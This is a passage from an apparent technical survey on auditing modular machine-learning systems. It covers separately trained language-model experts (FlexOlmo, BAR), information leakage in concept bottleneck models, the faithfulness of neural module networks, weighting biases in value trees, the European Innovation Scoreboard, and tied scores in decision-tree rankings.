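People accepted 57.8% of captions overall, but the rate varied widely by subject. They accepted every caption for pictures of vegetables, 80% for baseball and 58.6% for kitchens. Separate trees for each subject predicted people's judgements correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a single tree using content and 71% for a single tree using the state of the parts. Some of the advantage comes from the grouping itself, since always predicting success is right for every picture of vegetables.

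One decision tree shows that captions fail more often when the detector's confidence in their words is below 0.92. This is a useful warning to show a user, but it doesn't prove that a better detector would help, because unusual images could cause both low confidence and bad captions. Correcting the detector's output and running the system again, as in the earlier study, directly tests whether better detection improves the captions.

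Both studies depended on components that output words, which people can read and correct. Many newer systems, such as LLaVA, instead connect a vision model to a large language model through a learned layer that passes numbers, and nobody could write out by hand the numbers that a corrected vision model would have sent.

### Language-model experts trained apart

Developers have recently begun to train pieces of large language models separately. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) wanted to let organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. They used a mixture of experts, the design that Helm-Burger had hoped to divide into pieces small enough to audit. Developers normally train all the experts together, along with the router that chooses between them.

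In FlexOlmo, every organisation starts from the same public model with 7 billion parameters. It copies the model's blocks of neurons to make a new expert and trains the copy on its own data, while the original blocks and the attention layers stay frozen. Because the original blocks run alongside the copy during training, the new expert learns to work with them and so, indirectly, with everyone else's experts. Each organisation also trains a short list of numbers that the router uses to select tokens for its expert. Combining the experts means putting them side by side and stacking these lists.

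Shi and colleagues first tested this with public text and three experts, for mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Experts trained without the public model alongside | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with brief extra training of the router | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the data, with twice the computation | 51.5 |

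The experts added little unless they were trained against the shared model. With that training, the combined model came within four points of a model trained on all the data together, and it beat the 46.3 scored by a pooled model that used the same amount of computation. But it was worse at programming tasks than the code expert alone, scoring 17.3 to the expert's 22.4.

One weakness is that each expert learns to compete only with the public model. Suppose that, for some token, the router scores the public model at 3, the mathematics expert at 5 and the code expert at 6. Training compared each expert's score with the public model's but never with the other expert's, so the code expert's higher score doesn't necessarily make it the better choice. Shi and colleagues reduce the problem by slightly lowering every new expert's score, and the router's extra training reduces it further.

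FlexOlmo's experts learn mainly by predicting more text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Freezing the shared layers no longer worked at these stages. An expert for using tools had to learn new special tokens, and it scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen but 46.4 when training could change the layers that handle tokens. The researchers therefore let some shared layers change, averaged the resulting versions, and trained a new router on a small sample of data from every subject.

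The result, called BAR, scored 49.1 on average, compared with 50.5 for retraining one model on everything. Averaging all the weights of separately trained models gave only 6.5. BAR also makes upgrades easier. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed the score in every other subject by less than two points. However, the model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 after the new experts were all added, even though one expert is a frozen copy of the original blocks.

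In BAR, performance in a domain can depend on more than the expert named for it. The mathematics expert scored 55.8 on mathematics when combined with only the original blocks. In the full combined model, the mathematics score depends on how many of the five experts the router may use for each token.

| Experts in use | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 91.9 |
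| 3 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |

The combined model needs at least four experts, though two should be enough if the router reliably sent mathematics to the mathematics expert. Someone who had checked that expert alone could not assume that the combined model's answers come from it. The expert also now runs with averaged attention layers that it never trained with.

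No one has shown that a person could check such an expert. FlexOlmo's full version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, so each added expert has about 4 billion, more than 8,000 times the size Helm-Burger had in mind. The shared starting point also limits later changes. Morrison and colleagues say developers who want to upgrade the original model currently have to retrain every expert.

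## What training the parts together does to their meaning

The usual remedy for parts that connect badly is to train them together on the final task, so that each can adapt to the others. But a correct final answer doesn't show that every part did its own job. If the second part has learned to cancel the first part's error, the final answer is still correct, so training that scores only the final answer won't correct either part.

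Suppose experts approved both parts after finding that the comfort scores match people's opinions of the cars and that the verdict network responds sensibly to comfort. Joint training then changes the parameters of both networks, so the comfort scores may no longer match people's opinions. The experts assumed that match when they checked the verdict network. If engineers had proved that the scores stay within a range, they have to prove it again.

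### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in concept bottlenecks, where a first part turns the input into scores for named concepts and a second part has only those scores to work from. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train the two parts:

- *Independent training* teaches the first part to predict the concepts and the second part to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two parts meet only in use.
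- *Sequential training* teaches the first part in the same way, then trains the second part on the first part's predictions.
- *Joint training* adjusts both parts at once to reduce the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

One task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten features that radiologists had rated, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no features, such as whether the wings are a particular colour. The x-ray columns give root-mean-square errors.

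| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

Joint training looks like the best choice here. It lowers error on the birds by about four points, and its concept scores are about as accurate as those of the other methods.

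The models differed more when the researchers corrected their predicted concepts. Replacing two of the ten predicted x-ray features with the radiologists' values cut the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independently trained model did best, because its second part had learned from true values. For a joint model with λ at only 0.01, the corrections made the grades slightly worse, so its second part can't have been using the features as their names suggest.

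### How one score can carry two facts

Imagine a model that has to tell gulls from sparrows, with "has wings" as one of its concepts. Both birds have wings, so the true value is always yes and doesn't help. But the first part receives the whole photograph, and joint training favours any adjustment that makes the final answer better. The first part could learn to score sparrows 0.90 and gulls 0.93. A reader would take either score as a confident yes. The second part could compute

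P(gull) = 1 / (1 + exp(−200(s − 0.915))),

where s is the score, and so give a gull a 95% chance of being a gull and a sparrow only 5%.

Training strongly favors this. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, scoring a sparrow 0.90 instead of 0.93 adds about 0.03 to the concept error, but the error in the final answer falls from 0.69, the penalty for guessing, to 0.05. In Koh and colleagues' joint bird model, λ was 0.01, so each concept's error counted for even less.

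A test of concept accuracy would not detect the problem, because every bird has wings and every score is well above 0.5. But when an expert corrects a sparrow's score from 0.90 to 1, the model becomes certain that the sparrow is a gull. This is an example of *leakage*, in which an interface carries information beyond its stated meaning.

### One concept that does the work of ten

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) showed leakage by training x-ray models with a single concept each. The true value of one concept predicted the grade with an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models that passed on only one concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. Their second parts must therefore have relied mostly on information other than the named concept.

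The sequential models also beat the true value on nine of the ten features, though by at most 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues treated this as roughly equal performance, since the first part of a sequential model never trains on the grades and so isn't rewarded for passing on extra information about them.

Freezing a part keeps its behaviour the same but doesn't stop the next part from using its scores in ways nobody intended. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a first part to detect whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that included neither. They then froze this part and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using its scores. Both concepts were false for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The score for "is a 4" depends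 on how close an image comes to counting as a 4, and this differs from digit to digit, so the second part could use the scores to help tell odd from even.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when the list of concepts is incomplete. The answer depended on whether at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the bottleneck had units for only two. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The true values of two facts give an AUC of 0.875, yet the jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried the third fact. When they added an unlabelled unit for the missing fact, that unit didn't reliably learn the fact, and the named units still carried information about each other's facts.

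### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does:

leakage = max( 0, [ I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ] / H(y) ).

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value and y is the correct answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. With equal numbers of gulls and sparrows, the true value of "has wings" gives no information about the species, but the leaky score is enough to identify it with certainty, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure does the same for the information concepts give about each other.

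Experiments by Parisini and colleagues confirm that accuracy can hide the problem. Two models that classified simple pictures of shapes had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's task accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The model that lost accuracy had been trained with a tenth as much weight on the concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage measure and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the measure is a useful warning but doesn't replace trying the substitution.

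They also found that leakage tends to increase when the second part is too simple for the task. Designers often make this part a weighted sum so that people can read it. If the true relationship is more complicated, joint training can move the extra complexity into the concept scores. Shapiro's team had the same problem with the features in their easier chess endgame.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels no longer describe the images, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The paper also checks whether accuracy falls when true concepts replace predicted ones. Accuracy fell sharply for a "label-free" model, which learns without human concept labels. CHOQOLATE gets its concept scores from CLIP without such labels, so it needs the same check.

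A low leakage figure can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, one of which scores 0.002 while the others score between 0.05 and 0.11. That design predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so nothing needs to leak through them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that several other designs include a bypass around the concepts. The first check is therefore whether the answer depends on the interface at all.

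### Narrowing the interface

The most direct remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it on. The gull and the sparrow then both get a 1. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy back down to about 50% on data where the concepts had nothing to do with the answer.

Many yes-or-no values can still carry a lot of information together. Eight such values are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and the bird model has 112. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the images. Parisini and colleagues' measure wouldn't count this as leakage if the true values carried the same information, but a person would still be wrong to think the meanings of the concepts explained the answer.

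How much accuracy is lost by rounding depends on whether the concepts are sufficient for the task. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and trained second parts on the true values of those that remained. Accuracy fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. A leaky interface can hide this loss, which a strict one reveals. Even a milder restriction than rounding can reduce accuracy. When Koh and colleagues limited the scores in their joint bird model to between 0 and 1, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, though corrections worked better.

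Other remedies keep graded scores and discourage the extra information during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that predicts each internal value from its concept alone. The difference between scores of 0.90 and 0.93 for "has wings" would then count as an error, because the concept is true both times. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its training penalties consistently lowered two older leakage scores on three datasets. This is weak evidence of reduced leakage, because Parisini and colleagues found that both scores can be high for yes-or-no models that have no leakage by design.

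*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that leaked information about the answer can be useful when the concepts are incomplete, as long as it is well controlled, but that a concept should never carry information about another concept. That may be reasonable for a model whose users mainly want accuracy, but someone certifying an interface needs to know what the leaked information is, and a leakage score measures only how much there is.

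### Whether modules keep their jobs

A *neural module network* answers a question by joining small networks according to a readable program. To test whether "All the dogs are black" is true of a picture, one module finds the dogs, another picks out the black ones, and others count both groups and compare the totals. The modules form a tree, and their names make the reasoning look easy to check.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules did what their names suggest. For 536 examples, people marked what each module should have selected. The last column of the table shows how closely the modules' selections matched theirs, from 0 to 1. The best possible score was 0.89, because the modules had to choose from boxes that another program had drawn on the picture.

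| Version | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counter that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with earlier training on labelled module outputs | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module given only its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counter received details of the picture as well as the finder's output, so it could find the objects itself. In one example it gave the correct count, three, although the finder's probabilities were meaningless for most of the boxes. Limiting the counter's inputs strengthened the training incentive for the finder to find the objects.

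The words caused a similar problem, because when a language model reads "red car", its internal values for "car" can also include "red". The finder may then look only for red cars, which makes the colour module redundant. Giving the finder only the word "car" prevents this.

Together, the changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and raised agreement to 0.47, still far below the maximum. In a separate test on questions about written passages, training on intermediate outputs made the modules more faithful, and the final score rose slightly from 65.3 to 65.7. It also helped with unfamiliar questions. When Subramanian and colleagues trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, the score was 78.3 with this supervision and 32.3 without it. On pictures, however, the more faithful models did no better on unfamiliar combinations.

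These picture models were given the correct program for each sentence. A network that must also learn which module to use can fail in another way. For *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, each rule was a different weighted sum of two numbers, and the input stated which rule to use. The modular networks had one module for each rule.

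Networks forced to use a separate module for each rule usually performed best. Networks trained only on the final task didn't learn this arrangement. Some of their modules went almost unused while others handled several rules. The problem grew with the number of rules, and it persisted even when the routing step received only a number identifying the rule.

Mittal and colleagues measured the worst underuse as

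1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module),

where R is the number of modules. This is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if any module does none. Random routing also scores 0, even though every module then works on every rule. Figures showing that a network uses its modules evenly are therefore no evidence that the modules have separate jobs. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings, so better methods might produce more specialisation.

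### Routing among readable experts

Training may change what a module does, so one response is to make each module simple enough for people to read afterwards. In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022) use weighted sums or small decision trees as the experts in a mixture, and a router sends each item to one of them. They first train everything together, with penalties for unused experts and for experts that give similar answers, then freeze the experts and train the router alone. In one version of a model for predicting store sales, skipping this last step raised the error from 671 to 760.

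The same task shows what readability can cost.

| Model of store sales | Error |
|---|---|
| One weighted sum | 1,499 |
| 20 weighted sums, readable router | 1,299 |
| 20 small trees, readable router | 821 |
| 20 small trees, neural router | 548 |
| Ordinary neural network | 458 |

Much of the loss in accuracy comes from using a readable router. With a neural router, a person can follow how an expert reached its prediction but not why the router sent the item to that expert. On forecasting tasks such as electricity use, however, a readable router didn't reduce accuracy.

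Readable experts make drift easier to spot. Ismail and colleagues built artificial data in which each of three groups depended on a different input. A neural router sent most items to the intended experts, but the weights showed that one expert relied mainly on the wrong input.

They also asked 15 people to predict how a sales forecast would change when its inputs changed. People were right 69% of the time with the expert's own formula and 42% of the time with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an opaque model's output. The two explanations described different models, so some of the gap may come from the models themselves.

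### Splitting a concept into named sub-concepts

*Concept embedding models* replace each concept score with a list of numbers. For every concept they compute one list, v⁺, for when it is present and another, v⁻, for when it is absent. They pass on

p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻,

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. Training compares p with the true concept but never checks the lists directly, so the lists can carry almost anything. On a task about adding handwritten digits, an ordinary concept bottleneck was right 23% of the time and a concept embedding model 92%, although both predicted the supplied concepts equally well.

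Corrections are a poor test of whether these models use concepts as intended. The models practise with corrected concepts during training, and Parisini and colleagues found that some learn to put more information about the answer into whichever list a correction would select. A correction can then improve the answer just by selecting that extra information.

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, try to turn the extra information into concepts that people can name. They look for recurring patterns in the lists with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each list from a few patterns. A person can name a pattern by looking at the images that activate it most. They then train a new model, HiCEM, with these patterns as sub-concepts of the original concepts. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adds another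 level, so that "apple" can have "red apple" below it. If someone corrects the model by marking "apple" as present, the model can also mark the broader concept above it as present.

The hierarchy lowers accuracy only slightly. On the birds, HiCEM scored 74% and the deeper version 73%, compared with 76% for a concept embedding model without sub-concepts and 80% for an opaque network. The average AUC for the deeper version's discovered concepts ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 across five datasets. But these averages include only patterns that matched a list of concepts prepared in advance, so we can't tell from them how many of the other patterns would make sense to people. Correcting the discovered concepts could improve the answers, but for some concepts it had no effect or made the answers worse.

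ImageNet has no concept labels, so Hill and colleagues ran a user study on the sub-concepts found there and concluded that people could interpret them. Such a study can show that the name "red apple" fits the images that activate a pattern, but not that the list for "red apple" passes on nothing else. The new model can still put other information there, just as the old one could.

### What to check again after retraining

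Each remedy protects something different when engineers retrain the model.

| Remedy | What stays the same | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no interface | The number of different messages that can cross | Whether each yes still matches its concept, and whether the pattern of answers works as a code |
| Frozen first part | Its output for any given input | Whether the next part uses small differences that mean nothing to a reader |
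| Supervised intermediate values | The stated job of each part | Each part's outputs on new labelled examples |
| Readable experts | The type of formula | Every formula, and which items the router sends to it |
| Named sub-concepts | The names and their order in the tree | Whether each name still fits, what else its list carries, and what corrections do |

Most of these checks need people to supply the right intermediate values, as they did for the 536 picture examples. Engineers can reduce the work by first running the old and new versions on the same inputs. The experts can then start with the parts whose outputs have changed noticeably. They should still check the other parts, because even a change from 0.93 to 0.90 may be enough to affect the next part's output.

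## How tree shape limits a ranking

Retraining changes the numbers inside a tree of parts but not the tree's shape. In an aggregation tree, the shape makes some rankings impossible, whatever numbers the nodes contain.

### Preferences that cannot reverse

Suppose that doors and boot size meet at a node of their own, and everything else about the car enters elsewhere in the tree. The score then has the form

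U = F( g(doors, boot), z ),

where g is the node, z stands for all the other inputs, and F is the rest of the tree. Suppose also that F never falls when g rises. This holds in the trees that Bresson and colleagues study, because every node in them is non-decreasing.

Suppose one combination of doors and boot, a, scores higher than another, b, for some value of z. Then g(a) must be greater than g(b), since otherwise F could not have given a the higher score. Because g(a) is greater than g(b), a scores at least as high as b for every other value of z. Changing the price or the safety can therefore turn the preference into a tie but never reverse it.

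The proof works for groups of any size. It also holds if g falls when an input rises, so a table with an odd row like the one for comfort would still satisfy the rule. But it requires that no input in the group enter the tree anywhere else.

Consider an expert who cares more about boot size than doors in cheap cars, but more about doors in expensive ones. Car P scores 0.9 for its boot and 0.3 for its doors, and car Q has these scores the other way round. The expert prefers P when both cars are cheap and Q when both are expensive. No tree of non-decreasing nodes can express this if it joins doors and boot before price comes in. A tree that joins boot and price first can:

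b = min(price, boot), U = 0.4 doors + 0.6 b.

| Price of both cars | Price score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Expensive | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

This tree also has a limit, because the preference between a low price and a large boot can't depend on the doors. One node with all three inputs would avoid both limits but would be a larger part to check.

More data would not help a model with the wrong tree. The car tree combines doors and boot in the comfort node, well before it brings in price. Sebag lists the share of wrongly ordered pairs as the measure of NEUR-HCI's rankings. With this tree, NEUR-HCI would get at least one of the expert's two comparisons wrong or tied, however long it trained.

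Decision analysts call the condition preferential independence. A tree requires it only for the inputs below each node, while a weighted sum requires it for every possible group of inputs. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, writes that the stronger condition often fails and that analysts usually don't check it. An expert can test a proposed group before anyone sets a weight by comparing P with Q at a low price and again at a high one. A single reversal rules out the group, but a few consistent answers don't prove it safe, since other cars could still produce a reversal.

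### How grouping changes the weights

With weighted averages, a tree of any shape can produce every ranking that the flat version can. The shape can still change the ranking, because people choose the weights one node at a time.

With equal weights, three inputs to a flat model get 1/3 each. If the first two share a node and every node still uses equal weights, the three inputs get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. This change can reverse the ranking of two options.

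| Scores on the three inputs | Flat model | First two inputs grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

A designer can prevent this by giving the pair two thirds of the weight at the root. That requires keeping in mind how many inputs lie below each node, and experiments suggest that people don't fully adjust for this number.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the inputs in trees that described three objectives with three to six inputs in total. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. The effect appeared with several ways of asking for weights, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that people notice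 an input more when it is spelled out.

This effect is called the splitting bias. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed five studies of it, and all five found that splitting an objective changed its weight. The bias has appeared even when participants were told to avoid it.

Most of these experiments asked people to weight all the lowest-level inputs at once. In practice, people usually weight one level at a time and then multiply the weights. In Pöyhönen's example, one objective has a weight of 0.7 and its three inputs have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 within it, so their final weights are 0.14, 0.21 and 0.35. Extra detail can then have the opposite effect, because each input gets a smaller share if people don't raise the weight of a branch when it gets more inputs.

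Marttunen and colleagues looked for this pattern in 61 real decisions about energy and the environment. They had 103 sets of weights from trees with branches of unequal size. In 71% of these sets, inputs in the smallest branch had more weight on average than inputs in the largest. In about a third, the difference was close to what equal total weights for the two branches would produce. They call this the asymmetry bias, but nobody knows what weights these people would have given without a tree, and designers may have left an important objective undivided because everyone understood it.

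As an explanation, *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) proposes that people start from equal weights at each branching and adjust them too little. Employees of an electric utility gave weights both level by level and all at once, and the differences fitted this model. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign that people leave the weights equal, since the lowest weight among the main objectives averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. That doesn't rule out Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation, because people can adjust the weights a lot and still adjust them too little.

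Group averages can exaggerate the splitting bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over many people tend towards equal weights. An objective described by two inputs out of three will then tend to get about two thirds of the average weight, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's weights. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, looked at individuals and found that splitting an input sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. They argue that the weights people give mainly reflect the order of importance, and only partly how much more important one input is than another.

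This can work in both directions. Suppose someone's true weights are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, with B's weight split into 0.35 and 0.25 between its two halves. The person gets the order right but always spaces the numbers 0.1 apart.

| How the person gives points | Weight of B before the split | Total weight of B after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for the least important, then upwards | 0.67 | 0.50 |
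| 100 for the most important, then downwards | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Both starting points come from standard methods for asking about weights. Pöyhönen recommends that an analyst ask extra questions while collecting the weights, such as how they change when an input is divided, and discuss any inconsistency with the person answering. An expert checking a finished tree could do the same at any node whose branches differ a lot in size.

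### Ranking countries at every level

This choice of shape arises in the European Innovation Scoreboard, which ranks countries each year on indicators such as patent applications and public spending on research. The version with 27 indicators groups them into ten dimensions, and groups the dimensions into four pillars: framework conditions, investments, innovation activities and impacts. The overall index uses equal weights, and one of the Scoreboard's methodological reports suggested combining the indicators into dimensions first.

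Grouping the 27 indicators into a tree would change the ranking even if every node took a plain average. Public research spending has 1/27 of the weight in a flat average, or 3.7%. In the tree, which has four pillars, it would have 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 6.3%, because its pillar has two dimensions and its dimension has two indicators. The weight of patent applications would fall to 2.8%, because their pillar has three dimensions of three indicators each.

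In *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe with a hierarchy of interacting composite indicators* (2019), Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues replaced the equal weights with experts' preferences. They consulted three people each from universities, industry and government, in what they describe as a simulated decision process. The experts made comparisons without giving numbers, such as that investments matter more than impacts, and said which pillars or dimensions reinforce each other.

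A 2-additive Choquet integral of 27 indicators has 377 independent weights, and the experts in the university group made only 13 statements about them, so many sets of weights fit those statements. Corrente and colleagues drew a large sample of these sets, ranked 28 countries with each one, and counted how often each country took each position. They repeated this for every pillar. The table gives each country's most common position under the university group's preferences, with the share of samples in which it occurred.

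| Country | Overall | Framework conditions | Investments | Innovation activities | Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1 (74%) | 2 (>99%) | 2 (48%) | 6 (38%) | 4 (59%) |
| Denmark | 2 (74%) | 1 (>99%) | 1 (80%) | 7 (42%) | 12 (45%) |
| Finland | 3 (65%) | 3 (37%) | 3 (44%) | 4 (35%) | 13 (21%) |
| Germany | 5 (36%) | 16 (33%) | 4 (48%) | 1 (24%) | 6 (32%) |

An expert who is surprised by a country's overall position can look for the reason one level down, in the pillars. Ireland came 11th with the university group's preferences and 10th with industry's, but 5th with the government's. The government group rated impacts as the most important pillar. With that group's preferences, Ireland came first on impacts in 86% of samples, while its most common position on each of the other three pillars was 10th or 11th. Someone who doubts that Ireland belongs in the top five can therefore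 concentrate on the five indicators under impacts and the judgement that impacts matter most. Finland, which is weak on impacts, fell from 3rd with the university group to 6th with the government group.

The percentages measure how far the experts' statements determine the ranking. Germany's first place in innovation activities, at 24%, depends heavily on weights that nobody specified. Even a position with 100% could be wrong if the experts were mistaken or the indicators were poor measures of innovation.

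At the lowest level, an expert can inspect the converted indicators. Corrente and colleagues set the average country to 0.5 on each indicator and add or subtract one sixth for each standard deviation from the average, stopping at 0 and 1. This treats an average number of trademarks and average public research spending as equally satisfactory. A country's score also depends on which other countries are in the comparison, so it can change because another country has improved.

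Although the indicators are arranged in a tree, the model isn't an aggregation tree. The overall score comes directly from the 27 indicators, and any two of them can interact, even if they belong to different pillars. The score for a pillar uses only the interactions inside it. Suppose someone applied this method to the earlier formula,

U = 0.4 doors + 0.6 min(price, boot),

with doors and boot in one pillar and price in another. The interaction between price and boot crosses the pillars, so the first pillar's score would depend only on doors. Q would beat P on that pillar and equal it on price, yet P would still win overall when both cars are cheap. A country could likewise do at least as well as another on every pillar and still rank below it, which can't happen in a tree of non-decreasing nodes.

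A true tree with the Scoreboard's structure and 2-additive nodes would need only 64 independent weights instead of 377. It could still let investments and innovation activities reinforce each other, through an interaction between their pillar scores at the root. But it couldn't include an interaction specific to one pair of indicators from different pillars.

### Tied scores in routing trees

A routing tree's number of leaves also limits a ranking, because items that reach the same leaf normally get the same score. A tree that applies three yes-or-no tests to each item has eight leaves, and so at most eight different scores. If 10,000 items are spread evenly over the leaves, each leaf holds 1,250, and about 6.2 million of the 50 million possible pairs (12.5%) are tied.

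An aggregation tree that outputs words has the same problem. In the original car model, ties between two unacceptable cars alone make up 49% of all pairs. A numerical score such as U can take far more values, so ties are much less common.

Ties often result from training a tree to classify. Suppose a leaf contains 100 borrowers, 90 of whom repaid their loans. One more question would split them into 50 who all repaid and 50 of whom 40 repaid. The tree would predict "repaid" for both groups, so the question wouldn't change its accuracy, and a program designed to keep trees small would remove it, which is called *pruning*. But the question would improve the ranking. Without it, all 900 pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who didn't are tied. Adding it puts 500 of those pairs in the right order and leaves 400 tied, which raises the AUC within this group from 0.5 to 0.78, counting each tie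 as half.

Provost and Domingos (2003), in *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*, argued that this is why ordinary decision trees rank poorly. They demonstrated it with 100,000 artificial examples drawn from two overlapping bell curves. The standard program C4.5 made a single split, which is the best choice for accuracy but gives every example on the same side the same probability. Without pruning, the tree followed the true probabilities closely.

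They also changed how the tree scores its leaves. If all five training examples at a leaf are positive, an ordinary tree gives the next item that reaches it a probability of 1 of being positive, which is too confident. The *Laplace correction* replaces k/N with (k + 1)/(N + C), where k of the N examples at the leaf belong to the class and C is the number of classes. With two classes, the leaf's score becomes 6/7, or 0.86. Provost and Domingos tested both changes on 25 real datasets, along with *bagging*, which averages many trees trained on random samples of the data.

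| Change | Datasets with better ranking | Same | Worse | Average change in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace correction | 21 | 2 | 2 | +1.7 |
| Laplace correction and no pruning | 18 | 1 | 6 | +2.0 |
| No pruning, with the correction in both versions | 13 | 3 | 9 | +0.2 |
| Bagging | 24 | 1 | 0 | +7.3 |

On real data, most of the improvement to a single tree came from the correction. The effect of pruning was not statistically significant and varied widely between datasets. Leaving the tree unpruned raised the AUC from 68.4 to 76.7 on hepatitis data but lowered it from 98.2 to 94.6 on voting records. Provost and Domingos suggest that larger trees make finer distinctions but have fewer examples for estimating each one. Bagging worked best, but it averages many trees, so nobody can read the result as a single tree.

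Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy, in *Why Fuzzy Decision Trees are Good Rankers*, found stronger evidence against pruning. On 20 datasets, unpruned trees ranked significantly better than trees with the default amount of pruning when both used the Laplace correction. Without the correction, the difference was not significant. They think the correction helps mainly by breaking ties. A leaf with 40 positive examples out of 50 and one with 4 out of 5 both score 0.8, but after the correction they score 0.79 and 0.71, so the leaf with more evidence ranks higher.

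They also proved that splitting a leaf never lowers the AUC on the data used to score the leaves. A split can still lower the AUC on new data if small leaves get badly wrong scores. In their experiments, a lightly pruned tree sometimes did better than an unpruned one.

Better ranking can make the tree much harder to check. On income data, leaving the tree unpruned increased the number of different scores from about 180 to 1,250, and a tree needs at least as many leaves as it has scores. The AUC rose only from 0.893 to 0.897. On data about customers for caravan insurance, the pruned tree had about two scores and ranked no better than chance, while the unpruned tree had 78 scores and an AUC of 0.70. An expert would have good reason to accept the larger tree for the insurance data but not for the income data.

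*Fuzzy decision trees* produce more distinct scores from the same questions. An ordinary tree might send an item of size 179 down one branch and an item of size 181 down another. A fuzzy tree sends both items down both branches, in slightly different proportions, and combines the results. Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy report that these trees consistently ranked better than the best ordinary trees designed for ranking. But an expert may have to follow several paths to explain one score.

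### A chain that is already a ranking

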